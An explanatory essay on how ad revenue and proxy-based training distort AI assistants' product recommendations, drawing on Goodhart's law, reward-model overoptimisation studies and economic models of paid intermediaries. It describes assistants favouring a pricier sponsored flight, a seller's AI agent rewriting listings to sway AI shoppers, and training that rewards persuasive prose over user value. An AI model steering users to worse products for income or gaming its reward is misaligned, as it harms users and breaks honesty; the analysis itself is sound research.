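# How advertising revenue can distort an AI assistant's product recommendations

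## Goodhart's law and assistants paid by advertisers

People ask AI assistants such as ChatGPT what to buy, and some of the companies behind these assistants earn money from sellers. Suppose a user asks for a flight from Boston to Lisbon on a given day, and the assistant finds two that leave at about the same hour. One costs $420. The other costs $700 and pays the assistant's owner a commission on every ticket. A user who saw both would take the cheaper flight, but the owner earns money only if the user buys the more expensive one. *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 large language models on this conflict.

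The commission could lead the assistant to recommend the wrong flight, but so could its training. The company that trains the assistant cannot observe which flight is better for the user, so it trains the assistant to increase ratings, clicks and return visits. These may rise even when the recommendations don't serve the user any better.

Ads in assistants became a large business in 2026. By early December, ChatGPT's ad sales had reached an annualised $3 billion, according to OpenAI's finance chief (EconoTimes, *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate*, 2026).

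### How an assistant comes to recommend a product

A recommendation has roughly three origins, and money or error can enter at each.

During training, once a model can produce fluent text, people compare or rate its answers, and the company adjusts the model to make answers like the well-rated ones more likely. Because human raters are slow and expensive, companies also train a second model, called a reward model, to predict the ratings, and then train the assistant against those predictions. The assistant is then two steps removed from the user's interest, because the reward model is a proxy for the raters, whose judgments are themselves a proxy for that interest. A rater who reads a pleasant paragraph about a $700 flight may not know that a $420 flight existed.

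The system prompt contains the operator's standing instructions to the model, and the user normally does not see it. Wu and colleagues put the airline's sponsorship there, worded as a suggestion that the model could decline. Because each operator writes its own system prompt, the same model can be neutral on one company's website and biased on another's.

Finally, recommendations depend on what the assistant retrieves. Fares and stock change daily, so it fetches web pages or a shop's product data and chooses from the results. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026), an audit of popular chatbots, notes that the sources an assistant can use depend partly on which publishers have signed licensing deals with the AI company. Repeating the same request can also return different products, so a single odd recommendation is weak evidence of bias.

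Even the order of the retrieved list affects what an assistant recommends. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock online shop, showed AI shoppers eight listings in shuffled positions, and recorded what they bought. Position changed the choices substantially, even when the researchers replaced the web page with a plain ranked list of product data. Telling the models to ignore position made no significant difference. The particular biases will not carry over, because newer models have since replaced the ones tested, and an update to one of them during the study reversed its preference from the bottom row to the top. But whoever orders the list probably still has some influence over the recommendation, even when no ad appears on the screen and the prompt mentions no commission.

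### How advertisers pay

Advertisers pay per view, per click or per sale. Edelman, Ostrovsky and Schwarz (2006), in *Internet Advertising and the Generalized Second-Price Auction*, explain why all three methods remain in use. A seller cares about the cost of winning a paying customer, a search company cares about its revenue per search, and paying per click is a compromise between them. The commission in the flight example is payment per sale.

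ChatGPT's ads use the older units, views and clicks. According to *Ads in ChatGPT*, OpenAI's help page for advertisers, a seller can pay for either, and can also ask the system to aim for "conversions", such as purchases, while still paying by the click. PPC Land, a trade publication, reports a default maximum bid of $60 per thousand views and a suggested starting bid from OpenAI of $3 to $5 per click. At $4 per click, a thousand views bring in $60 only if 15 viewers click. So a platform that sells clicks has a strong reason to get good at predicting them, and one that sells on commission has the same reason to get good at predicting sales.

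OpenAI chooses among eligible ads with what it calls a "relevance-weighted, second-price auction". Its help page gives no formula, but Google's search auction, as described by Edelman and colleagues, shows how such a system can work. The platform multiplies each bid by a quality score, which in Google's first version was the estimated chance of a click. The ad with the highest result wins, and the advertiser pays the lowest bid that would still have beaten the runner-up.

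Take two airlines:

- Airline A bids $5 per click, and 2 in 100 viewers would click. Its score is 5 × 0.02 = 0.10.
- Airline B bids $3 per click, and 4 in 100 viewers would click. Its score is 3 × 0.04 = 0.12.

B wins with the lower bid and pays $2.50 per click, the price at which its score equals A's ($2.50 × 0.04 = 0.10). The platform therefore expects to earn 10 cents each time it shows the ad. If the platform had ranked by bid alone, A would have won and paid B's bid of $3 per click, and the platform would have expected only 6 cents per showing. The second-price rule also makes bids more stable. Under an earlier design, in which winners paid their own bids, advertisers kept outbidding one another by a cent and then cutting back.

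In this example the platform earns more by showing the ad that more people want to open. This is a reason to expect ads to do less harm than the flight case suggests, and it applies most directly to ads that are separate from the answer. ChatGPT's ads appear below the answer, and *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) found that clearly labelled units were the common pattern among assistants that carried ads in May 2026. But the argument depends on how well clicks reflect what is useful to people, and Airline B might get its clicks from a headline fare that hardly anyone can book.

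### Goodhart's law and its four variants

A click is a proxy, something a company can count in place of something it cares about but cannot count. Goodhart's law, which applies to such proxies, holds that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control ...". Charles Goodhart, an economist who advised the Bank of England, stated it in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy. McIntyre (2000), in a short history of the law, cites the explanation that this happens in monetary policy because financial institutions can easily devise new types of asset that escape the authorities' controls.

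The popular wording came later, from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's *'Improving ratings'* (1997), which is about audits of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." This is somewhat too strong, since many targets remain useful measures, and it doesn't explain why the others fail. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates four mechanisms of failure, which often occur together. It extends Garrabrant's earlier essay *Goodhart Taxonomy* (2017), which also proposes a different remedy for each mechanism.

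*Regressional* Goodhart can arise from noise alone. If the measure M equals the goal G plus random error, choosing the option with the highest M favours lucky errors as well as high G. *Calibration Matters* (Fan, Si and Zhang, 2022) gives an advertising example. Two ads each have a true click rate of 0.5. For each ad, a model independently predicts 0.6 or 0.4 with equal probability, so its predictions are right on average. The platform then shows the ad with the higher prediction. In three cases out of four, at least one ad scores 0.6, so the average prediction for the chosen ad is ¾ × 0.6 + ¼ × 0.4 = 0.55. Selection alone has raised the average estimate 10% above the true rate, and since bids depend on such estimates, advertisers may overpay. The user loses little, and Garrabrant regards this as the most benign variant, because the top-scoring option is still the best bet and a more accurate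 measure shrinks the error.

In the *extremal* variant, the measure tracks the goal over the ordinary range but not outside it. An example is the reserve price, the lowest bid that an ad auction accepts. Raising it from zero removes the weakest ads, so better organic results (results whose place nobody has paid for) move up and users are happier. If the platform keeps raising the reserve, it begins to remove ads that would have served users better than the organic results that replace them, and users become less happy. A company that had concluded from modest changes that fewer ads make users happier would raise the reserve too far. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay on the theory of AI agents, describes this variant as harder to anticipate than the regressional one, because behaviour changes sharply as optimisation grows stronger. Garrabrant's remedy is to settle for a high score within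 the familiar range.

*Causal* Goodhart arises when a measure and a goal move together but the measure doesn't cause the goal. eBay paid search engines for ads, and people who clicked on them often went on to buy. *Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness* (Blake, Nosko and Tadelis, 2015) used large field experiments to show that the true returns were a fraction of what non-experimental estimates implied. Ads on searches for eBay's own brand had no measurable short-term benefit. People who already intended to buy were clicking the ads and then buying, so paying for more clicks did not create more intention. The advertiser bore the cost in this case, but an assistant's training can contain the same mistake. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a hypothetical example in which informative answers tend to be long, so a reward model may learn to reward length,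 and training against it then produces longer answers that are no better. The natural way to check for this mistake is to change the measure in an experiment and see whether the goal changes too.

The *adversarial* variant involves a second party who has a different goal and knows which measure the optimiser uses. Goodhart's own case was of this kind, with banks as the adversary. In the mock shop of Allouah and colleagues, the adversary was an AI agent working for a seller, which studied competitors' sales data and rewrote one product's description. A single rewrite significantly raised the product's share of purchases in a quarter of the experiments, and the average gain was 2.5 to 6 percentage points, depending on the AI shopper. This is a large gain from changing a few words, since an even split among the eight products on the page would give each 12.5%. Some of the gain may be legitimate,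 because a clearer description can help a buyer find the right product, but the experiment measured market share and not whether anyone got a better product. Garrabrant suggests keeping the measure secret from ordinary adversaries, though this is hard when any seller can query the assistant all day. Garrabrant also admits that very little is known about how to defeat this variant in general.

### Trade-off loss and proxy loss

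*User value* is how good the recommended product is for the user, price included, judged with full information. Companies can't record user value, but they can record *measured satisfaction*, such as ratings, return visits and survey answers. In March, OpenAI (2026) reported that its ads pilot had shown "no impact on consumer trust metrics" and that users seldom dismissed the ads. Both findings concern measured satisfaction. These are sensible things to track, but a user who never hears of the $420 flight has no reason to trust the assistant less.

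A *mixed objective* is a score equal to measured satisfaction plus ad income multiplied by a weight w. A company may write this formula into its software, or it may arrive at one informally by keeping changes that raise revenue without visibly lowering ratings.

Suppose that, on a ten-point scale, the cheap flight is worth 8 to the user, the expensive one is worth 5 to the user, and the commission is worth 4 to the company.

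Suppose first that the company measures satisfaction perfectly and sets w to 1. The cheap flight scores 8 and the expensive one scores 5 + 4 = 9, so the assistant recommends the expensive one. The user is 3 points worse off, a *trade-off loss* that occurs because the objective explicitly gives weight to ad income.

If w is zero, the commission has no effect, but the raters can still be wrong. Suppose they give the expensive flight a 9 because the answer described the legroom at length and left out the cheaper flight's fare. The assistant again recommends the expensive flight and the user again loses 3 points, this time because optimisation has exploited an error in measured satisfaction. This is called *proxy loss*, and it can happen with an assistant that has never carried an ad.

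The causes can also combine. Suppose w is 0.5 and raters overrate the expensive flight by 2 points. It then scores 5 + 2 + 2 = 9 and beats the cheap flight's 8. With only the commission or only the rating error, it would score 7 and lose. Removing either would fix the recommendation, so it is somewhat artificial to blame only one.

Trade-off loss is easier to find than proxy loss. A researcher can delete the commission from the system prompt and see whether the recommendation changes, and a company can compare users who see ads with a holdout group who don't. The company's satisfaction figures should also show some of the loss, since optimising the objective lowers measured satisfaction to raise income. Those figures don't reveal proxy loss, because the error that causes it also inflates them. Detecting it requires a measure that the system was not optimising, such as the fares actually on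 sale that day, or an experiment in which the researcher determined in advance which product was best.

Trade-off loss and proxy loss also have different remedies. A company can reduce trade-off loss by lowering w, keeping ads out of the answer, or charging a subscription. It may also defend some of this loss as a fair exchange for a free service, and users who know the terms could reasonably agree. It can't defend proxy loss this way, because nobody knows how large that loss is or has consented to it. Reducing proxy loss takes better measurement or gentler optimisation, and a ban on ads would leave much of it in place. Advertising still affects which errors remain, because a company has less reason to look for rating errors that favour its sponsors than to correct those that favour products it earns nothing on.

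## The mathematics of mixing user satisfaction with ad income

The mixed objective scores each product as measured satisfaction plus w times ad income. Measured satisfaction equals user value plus a positive or negative error. The weight w is an exchange rate, so at w = 0.5 the company will give up half a point of measured satisfaction for one more unit of ad income. An outsider can try to infer w from an assistant's choices, as Wu and colleagues did by fitting a utility model to the choices of language models.

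### Four products and one weight

Suppose an assistant must recommend one of these four products:

| Product | User value | Measured satisfaction | Error | Ad income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 9 | −1 | 0 |
| B | 8 | 8.5 | +0.5 | 2 |
| C | 4 | 8.8 | +4.8 | 3 |
| D | 3 | 5 | +2 | 6 |

A is the best product, and its seller pays nothing. C is a poor product that people rate almost as highly as A, perhaps because its faults take a month to show.

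If the company could measure user value exactly, A would score 10 at any weight w, B would score 8 + 2w, C would score 4 + 3w, and D would score 3 + 6w. B ties with A at w = 1, D ties with B at w = 1.25, and C never has the highest score. The user therefore gets the best product until the company values a unit of income as highly as a unit of user value.

In practice the company can use only satisfaction as measured by ratings. If w is the weight on ad income, A scores 9, B scores 8.5 + 2w, C scores 8.8 + 3w, and D scores 5 + 6w. C's rating is 0.2 points lower than A's, but C earns 3 more units of income, so it overtakes A at w = 0.2 ÷ 3, or about 0.07. C then leads until D overtakes it at about w = 1.27. B never wins, because C has both a higher rating and more income.

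The difference between the two ways of scoring separates trade-off loss from proxy loss:

| w | Winner on user value | Winner on measured satisfaction | Trade-off loss | Proxy loss | User's total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A | A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | A | C | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| 1.1 | B | C | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 1.3 | D | D | 7 | 0 | 7 |

At w = 0.1, the user loses 6 of 10 units. The company sees measured satisfaction fall from 9 to 8.8, about 2%, while income rises from 0 to 3. A manager would probably consider this a good trade. As in the flight example with combined causes, neither the rating errors nor the weight would have caused this harm alone.

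These numbers were chosen to produce a bad result. In general, a paying product overtakes a better one when w exceeds the gap in measured satisfaction divided by the gap in income. The gap in user value doesn't appear in that formula, so a tiny weight can do great harm, but only when the products' satisfaction ratings are nearly tied. If people had rated C at 6 instead of 8.8, C would have needed a weight of 1 to overtake A. How much a small weight harms users overall depends on how often products with nearly equal ratings differ greatly in value.

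### Choosing the best of many

A real assistant may choose among hundreds of listings, and its training favours some of the many answers it could write. Having more candidates makes it more likely that one has a very large error.

Start with the mildest case. Set w to zero, and suppose that user value and error are independent and that both follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with a variance of 1. The assistant picks the highest score among n candidates. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* gives a formula for how much of a high score is real: the variance of the true value divided by the variance of the true value plus the variance of the error. Here that is one half. Combined with the standard figures for the largest of n normal draws, it gives these averages, measured in standard deviations of user value above an ordinary product:

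| Candidates | Score of the winner | User value of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 |

The company overestimates its success by a factor of two, but users still gain from every increase in n.

Ad income can be added as a third quantity, also normal with a variance of 1 and unrelated to the other two. With 100 candidates, the winner's average user value is then 2.51 ÷ √(2 + w²), which is 1.77 at w = 0, 1.67 at w = 0.5 and 1.45 at w = 1. At w = 0.07, the weight that reduced user value by 6 units in the four-product example, the loss is about 0.1%. At small weights, income unrelated to quality changes some close decisions, but it favours the better product nearly as often as the worse one.

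This reassuring result assumes that income and error are independent. If the sellers who pay most also tend to have the products people overrate, with a correlation of 0.5 between income and error, then at a weight of 0.5 users lose about 15% of the gain from selection instead of 6%. Such a correlation is plausible, since a seller with money for commissions probably also has money for flattering descriptions.

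Experiments also suggest that real errors do more harm than this model predicts. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, a large reward model stood in for human judges, and smaller models learned to predict its ratings. The researchers then used a small model to pick the best of n answers, with n as high as 60,000. As n grew, the large model's rating of the chosen answers first rose and then fell. Independent, normally distributed errors can't produce a fall, so the errors must have had a different distribution or depended on quality.

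It takes much more feedback to delay the problem even modestly. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) reports a similar experiment with 600 to 300,000 comparisons as training data and up to 8,192 candidate answers. The largest true gain from selection grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. In the simplest version of that formula, this 500-fold increase in data raises the maximum gain by only about 40%. A plain logarithm fits the smallest model's results almost as well, and the judge was again a model rather than a person. With either formula, a company with few ratings for a type of product should not expect much from searching through more candidates.

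### Heavy-tailed errors

When user value and error are normally distributed, extreme values of either are so rare that a very high score usually reflects some of both. A product that scores 4 in the model above is about 55 times more likely to have 2 points of user value and 2 of error than 0 points of user value and 4 of error.

Extreme values are much more common in a heavy-tailed distribution. One example is a power law, in which doubling the size of an error divides its frequency by a fixed factor. If errors follow a power law and user value does not, a single huge error is by far the most likely explanation for a very high score. Most products at the top of the ranking are then there because of errors in their scores.

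In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) analyze how errors in a measure affect selection. In one of their cases, the goal lies between fixed limits and independent errors follow a power law. As selection tightens, the average value of the chosen options rises, then drops sharply, and ends at the average for random choice. By their rule of thumb, a measure with a correlation of 0.9 with the goal supports choosing the top 49% of options, but no smaller share. A correlation of 0.99 supports choosing the top 14%. Choosing the top 1%, as an assistant does when it recommends one product in a hundred, requires a correlation of 0.99995. The rule does not apply to normally distributed errors, and if true value has a heavier tail than the error, the measure gets better as selection tightens.

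These results assume that errors are unrelated to user value. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops that assumption and names the possible outcomes. The middle row below comes from the 2024 paper, which called it "strong" because the correlation between measure and goal turns negative among the top scorers.

| User value | Error | User value of the winners as selection tightens | Term used by Majka and El-Mhamdi |
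|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal, and less variable than user value | Keeps rising | Benign |
| Between fixed limits | Power law, independent of user value | Rises, then returns to average | Weak |
| Exponential | Power law, largest where user value is low | Ends at its minimum | Strong |

The last row is the most worrying for shopping, because inflated ratings benefit bad products most. The harm can occur without heavy tails. Suppose user value and errors are normally distributed, and the errors have four times the variance of user value and a correlation of −0.75 with it. Each extra point of score then means a quarter of a point less user value on average. Majka and El-Mhamdi's benign result excludes this case by requiring user value to vary more than the errors do.

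*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) reports tests of whether the scores from two open reward models have heavy or light tails. The tests involved scoring tens of thousands of sampled texts and searching for strings of words with extremely high scores. The scores looked mostly normally distributed, and the search found nothing dramatic. This is mildly reassuring, but both models were small by current standards, and the paper expects errors in practice to depend on quality.

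Ad income can also be heavy-tailed. Like the rating error, the whole of w × income is a departure from user value. The commission on a mortgage can be thousands of times the commission on a paperback, and multiplying a heavy-tailed quantity by a small w leaves it heavy-tailed. An assistant that ranked everything it could suggest would therefore tend to suggest whatever paid most, even when w is small. Ranking only products that answer the same request reduces this risk, because their commissions are usually closer together.

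Heavy tails might also arise from the assistant's influence on its users. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a recommender whose user gradually comes to prefer whatever the system has shown. They ranked 100,000 versions of the system by a measure that underestimated this drift but had a correlation of 0.8 with the true goal. The top-ranked version scored 986 on that goal, while the best version scored 56,539. The gap is so large in large part because their satisfaction formula scores an almost perfect match enormously higher than a near miss. They present the simulation as a suggestive example, not as compelling evidence.

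### What the score leaves out

A score can also fail because it ignores something entirely, such as whether a cheaper flight existed.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models what people care about as a list of attributes, only some of which count towards the score a system optimises. Raising any attribute uses up a scarce resource, such as the user's attention. The paper proves that if the optimisation settles, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the system could increase the score by lowering that attribute a little and using the freed resource to raise one that counts, so the optimisation would not have settled.

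Their main example is a content feed with four attributes: ad revenue, engagement quality, diversity of content and community well-being. Overall value is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The score counts only ad revenue and engagement quality. Suppose the feed starts at 1, 1, 7 and 7, and that no attribute can fall below zero:

| | Ad revenue | Engagement quality | Diversity | Well-being | Score | Overall value | Value without ad revenue |
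|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 | 15 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 15 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 | 7.1 |

The score rises throughout, while overall value rises to 20 and then falls below where it began. The last column, which is closer to user value, could reach 17.3 with no ads. A company that measured all four attributes and weighted them equally would stop midway, with a trade-off loss of 2.3. The company that can't measure diversity or well-being continues to the end, and its users lose another 7.9 as proxy loss.

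Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's stronger theorem gives conditions under which overall value eventually falls below any given level. The score must never change, and optimisation must run to its limit. Pushing far enough in any direction must become impossible or undesirable, which diminishing returns usually ensure. Some omitted attribute must also be able to fall far enough.

Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, objects that the theorem depends heavily on this last condition. Neth gives an example with two attributes, only one of which counts towards the score. If both start at 2, full optimisation raises overall value from 4 to about 4.25. If both start at 3, it lowers overall value from 6 to the same 4.25. The damage is limited because the omitted attribute can't fall below zero. Neth also points out that the theorem excludes any case where there is a limit to how bad things can get, although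 proxies obviously fail in such cases too.

Neth's replacement condition is easier to apply. Under this condition, fully optimising a score leaves people worse off than before if they already have some good that the score omits, and nothing else could make up for losing it completely. For a shopping assistant, that good might be honest comparison with rival products, which users could lose if the assistant already provides it. Optimising even a crude score can improve a service that is poor to begin with.

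*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives a more extreme result. Under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable system causes disaster when it pursues almost any fixed objective about outcomes, while a system with the right limits on its capabilities does something valuable. Specifying the objective well enough to avoid disaster would take an impractical amount of information about what people want. The paper's examples involve systems with broad powers, such as running the software behind an energy grid. An assistant that only picks one item from a list has few ways to go badly wrong, but it has more if it also writes the descriptions, remembers the user and completes the purchase.

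Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose either keeping the omitted attributes fixed or regularly revising the score so that it covers what currently matters most. Neth replies that both remedies require measuring the things that were too hard to measure. Neth more modestly suggests stopping when things are getting worse overall, which someone may be able to notice without knowing exactly why.

### Why a proxy helps first and harms later

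*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) uses geometry to explain why pursuing a proxy can first help the true goal and then harm it. The paper represents everything a system could do as a region with flat sides. The proxy increases in one direction across this region, and the true goal increases in another. If the angle between the two directions is less than 90 degrees, moving in the proxy's direction raises both at first. Eventually the system reaches a side of the region and has to move along it, which may raise the proxy while lowering the goal.

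Suppose an answer contains x units of user value and y units of persuasiveness. Its rating is x + y, but only x benefits the user. Finding a better product takes twice as much effort per unit as polishing the prose, and total effort is limited, so 2x + y ≤ 6, with x, y ≥ 0. Training starts at x = 1 and y = 1.

At first both quantities rise together, until effort runs out at x = 2 and y = 2. By then the score has risen from 2 to 4, and user value from 1 to 2. After that, the score can rise only by trading user value for persuasion, since giving up one unit of value frees enough effort for two units of persuasion. Training ends at x = 0 and y = 6, with a score of 6 and the user worse off than at the start.

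Karwowski and colleagues' early-stopping remedy tracks how fast the score rises per unit of change in behaviour. The company must first decide how large the angle between the score and the true goal could be. Training stops when the rate falls below the steepest possible rate multiplied by the sine of that angle. In the example, the angle is 45 degrees and the steepest rate is 1.41, so the threshold is 1. The score rises at 1.41 on the first stretch and 0.45 on the second, so training stops at x = 2 and y = 2, the best point on the path.

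The rule can also stop too early. If users had wanted y and not x, the angle would still be 45 degrees and the rule would still stop at 2, although continuing would have given them 6. In the paper's experiments, the rule prevented every fall in true reward, but it also gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. If the company underestimates the angle, the protection can fail completely.

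Without the rule, true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. The experiments used small simulated worlds with randomly generated goals, so the figure is weak evidence of how often shopping assistants go wrong. It does show that a wrong score often causes no decline.

Giving weight to ad income widens the angle between the assistant's score and user value. If income is at right angles to user value and measured on the same scale, a weight of 0.1 turns an otherwise accurate score by about 6 degrees, and a weight of 1 turns it by 45. A company that raises this weight should therefore also optimise the score less hard, though its commercial incentives probably favour optimising it harder.

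### Ad income is a proxy too

The ad income term in the mixed objective is also an imperfect measure. A company records the commission it earned this month, but its owners presumably care about income over many years.

Product C pays the company 3. If a buyer who regrets the purchase stops using the assistant, and this costs the company 5 in later income, C's true contribution is 3 − 5 = −2. With that figure in the objective, C scores 8.8 − 2w and can never overtake A. If the other products' incomes were right, A ranks first until w = 0.25, then B until w = 0.875, and then D. At w = 0.1, the user's loss falls from 6 to zero, although nobody has corrected the ratings.

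Some of the harm to users is therefore also a mistake by the company's own standards, and better accounting would remove it. This is true only if buyers notice the fault, blame the assistant and have another one to switch to. If the buyer blames only the manufacturer, C really is worth 3 to the company.

### When little goes wrong

A simple inequality sets a limit on the damage. Suppose the assistant recommends one product when another is best for the user. The recommended product must have scored at least as high, and rearranging the two scores gives:

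user's loss ≤ w × (extra ad income) + (error of the recommended product − error of the best one)

For product C at w = 0.1, the limit is 0.3 + 5.8 = 6.1, just above the actual loss of 6. The errors contribute 5.8 of the 6.1.

Income has little effect on the recommendation when its weight, w, is small or when the candidates pay similar amounts. If every seller pays the same fee, income has no effect, whatever the value of w. Capping the income counted for each recommendation limits its effect too. If the cap is 1 unit and w is 0.1, income can't outweigh a loss of more than 0.1 points of measured satisfaction. The cap also removes the heavy tail of very large commissions. Kwa and colleagues note that limiting the reward in this way prevents the worst outcome in their model.

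The error term depends only on how errors differ between products. If people overrate every product by 2 points, the ranking stays the same and nobody loses anything. Independent errors with light tails also do limited harm. Kwa and colleagues proved that under such errors, true value can rise without limit as optimisation gets stronger. Errors also matter little when the candidates have nearly equal user value, as when two shops sell the same headphones at the same price.

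Ad income can correct a rating error. Suppose people underrate A slightly more, at 8.7, so that C leads with 8.8, and A's seller pays the commission of 3 while C's pays nothing. With w = 0, the assistant recommends C, and the user loses 6. With w = 0.1, A scores 9, and the assistant recommends it instead. This can happen when good products sell well enough for their makers to outbid the rest. The correction fails when the products with the highest margins are the worst value, as with the $700 flight.

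## Economic models of recommenders paid by sellers

The four-product example treated prices and commissions as fixed. In a real market, sellers change both once they know an assistant can send them customers, and users may stop following advice they distrust. Economists modelled these reactions for salesmen, financial advisers, shopping malls and search engines long before chatbots existed.

### Rewarding only what a company can measure

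Holmström and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991) models an employee who divides effort between several tasks when the employer can measure the results of only some of them. If effort on one task makes effort on another more tiring, a bonus for the measured task draws effort away from the unmeasured one. When the unmeasured task matters enough, the employer does best to offer a weak bonus or a flat salary, even if the measure of the measured task is perfectly accurate.

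A company that runs an assistant can measure ad income more easily than recommendation quality, so strong targets for ad income will tend to pull staff time away from quality. Holmström and Milgrom's analysis also favours giving easily measured tasks and hard-to-measure tasks to different people. A promise of *answer independence*, meaning that the company chooses ads separately from the answer and doesn't let them alter it, applies much the same idea. The promise protects users only as long as nobody rewards the team behind the answers for ad income.

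### Sending users to the wrong seller first

In *Why Do Intermediaries Divert Search?*, Hagiu and Jullien (2007) asked why a business that helps people find things would make them search longer than they want. Supermarkets, for example, put milk at the back of the store, and fashion magazines hide the table of contents among the ads.

In their model, each user prefers one of two stores but doesn't know which is which. The intermediary knows, and it decides how often to send users to their preferred store first. Every visit takes the user some effort and earns the intermediary a fee. A user sent to the wrong store often goes on to the right one, in which case the intermediary collects two fees. But users know how accurate the guidance is, and those who find searching hardest stay away if the guidance is poor.

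Suppose a visit to the preferred store is worth $60 to a user, a visit to the other store is worth $20, and the cost of a visit varies evenly across users from $0 to $100. The preferred store pays the intermediary $1 per visit, and the other store pays $3. With accurate guidance, 60 of every 100 people use the service, 20 visit both stores, and the intermediary earns $120. With random guidance, only 47 people use the service, but the intermediary earns $147. If the other store paid 50 cents per visit instead, the intermediary would earn more with accurate guidance ($70) than with random guidance ($63). When visit costs are spread evenly like this, diverting users raises the intermediary's revenue if and only if the other store pays more per visit than the preferred one.

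The harm in this model is fairly mild, because diverted users still reach the store they prefer. If an assistant names only one product, users may not reach the one they prefer. Hagiu and Jullien also found a motive for diversion that can partly help users. Diversion can push stores to lower their prices, because more of their visitors don't especially want what they sell.

### Commissions and prices

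*Paying for prominence* (Armstrong and Zhou, 2011) models sellers who pay a salesman by commission. The salesman promotes the product with the highest commission and steers uninformed customers to the more expensive product. On a price comparison site where sellers advertise their prices and customers look at the cheapest first, sellers instead attract attention with low prices. Prices there even fall when searching becomes harder, because being seen first is then worth more.

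Prominence can help consumers when quality varies. In *Prominence and consumer search*, Armstrong, Vickers and Zhou found that making one firm prominent typically leaves consumers worse off if all firms are equally good. If quality differs, the firm with the best product has the most to gain from prominence, and consumers benefit when that firm is made prominent. This benefit disappears when the products with the highest margins are the worst value.

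Commissions can raise prices even when they don't bias recommendations. De Cornière and Taylor (2019), in *A Model of Biased Intermediation*, cite a model by Teh and Wright in which competing sellers all offer an intermediary the same commission. The intermediary has no reason to favour any of them, but the sellers pass the commission on to their customers. Edelman and Wright (2015), in *Price Coherence and Excessive Intermediation*, found a related problem when an intermediary forbids sellers to charge more for purchases made through it. Buyers then have no reason to avoid the intermediary, so too many of them use it and retail prices rise. An audit that checked only whether an AI assistant ranked products fairly would miss both effects.

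*Competition through Commissions and Kickbacks* (Inderst and Ottaviani, 2012) shows that disclosing commissions to reduce biased advice can backfire. In the model, sellers compete by paying commissions to an adviser who also cares whether the product suits the client. A seller with lower costs can afford a higher commission, so commissions move some sales towards the product that is cheaper to supply. Disclosing or capping commissions reduces the bias, but it also reduces this shift towards the cheaper product.

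*Intermediary Commissions in a Regulated Market with Heterogeneous Customers* (Alcalde and Vial, 2020) studies a retirement market in which two successive reforms narrowed the gap between the commissions on different products. Some patterns in demand were consistent with biased advice, as the theory predicts, but others were less intuitive.

### When bias hurts users

Most of these models assume that a seller earns more per customer by giving customers a worse deal, which de Cornière and Taylor call *conflict*. They call the opposite case *congruence*. For example, a free website funded by ads earns more per visitor by offering better content if advertisers pay more to appear beside it. Their model has two sellers, one of which owns the intermediary.

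In the conflict case, two sellers compete only on price, every user relies on the intermediary, and a badly matched product costs a user up to $100 in inconvenience. With honest advice, each seller adds a mark-up of $100 to its costs. If the intermediary wrongly sends 15% of users to its own seller, the model's equations give a mark-up of $110 for that seller, which has more captive customers, and $90 for its rival. The average user loses only $1.25, because the rival's price cut offsets most of the harm. The loss grows with the square of the bias, so misdirecting 30% of users costs the average user $5.

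As an example of congruence, suppose that two free websites each earn 1 plus their quality per visitor, that quality q costs q² to produce, and that a bad match reduces a visitor's benefit by up to 1. With honest advice, both sites choose a quality of 0.67, and the average visitor gains 0.42. If the intermediary misdirects 15% of visitors to its own site, that site raises its quality to 0.97, because the investment now earns revenue from more visitors. The rival cuts its quality to 0.37, but few people go there, so the average visitor's gain rises to 0.48. If quality cost twice as much to produce, the same bias would make visitors worse off.

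Shopping is probably closer to conflict between sellers' and consumers' payoffs, since price matters so much. De Cornière and Taylor classify price comparison sites as cases of conflict, and free maps and browsers as cases of congruence.

They also tested two remedies. Requiring the intermediary to recommend both sellers equally often removes the bias but hurts consumers in both cases, because sellers then have no reason to compete for anyone who relies on the advice. Forcing the intermediary to sell its stake doesn't remove the bias, because the intermediary can still sell the recommendation to the seller with the higher mark-up, an arrangement that resembles an assistant funded by ads. Under conflict, consumers still do better than when the intermediary owns a seller, since paying for the recommendation reduces the gain from a high mark-up.

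Users can receive bad recommendations even when they know the policy behind them. *Inflated Recommendations* (Peitz and Sobolev, 2025) models a company that sells one product to flexible customers, who all value it equally, and picky ones, for whom it is equally likely to be a good or bad match. Suppose the product costs $75 to make and is worth $90 to a flexible customer, $110 to a picky customer with a good match and $30 to one with a bad match. The company can charge $90 and recommend the product to every picky customer with a good match and a third of those with a bad one. A recommended product is then a good match for three in four picky customers, so its expected value to them is ¾ × $110 + ¼ × $30 = $90. They have no reason to refuse it at that price, although a quarter of those who buy it will regret it.

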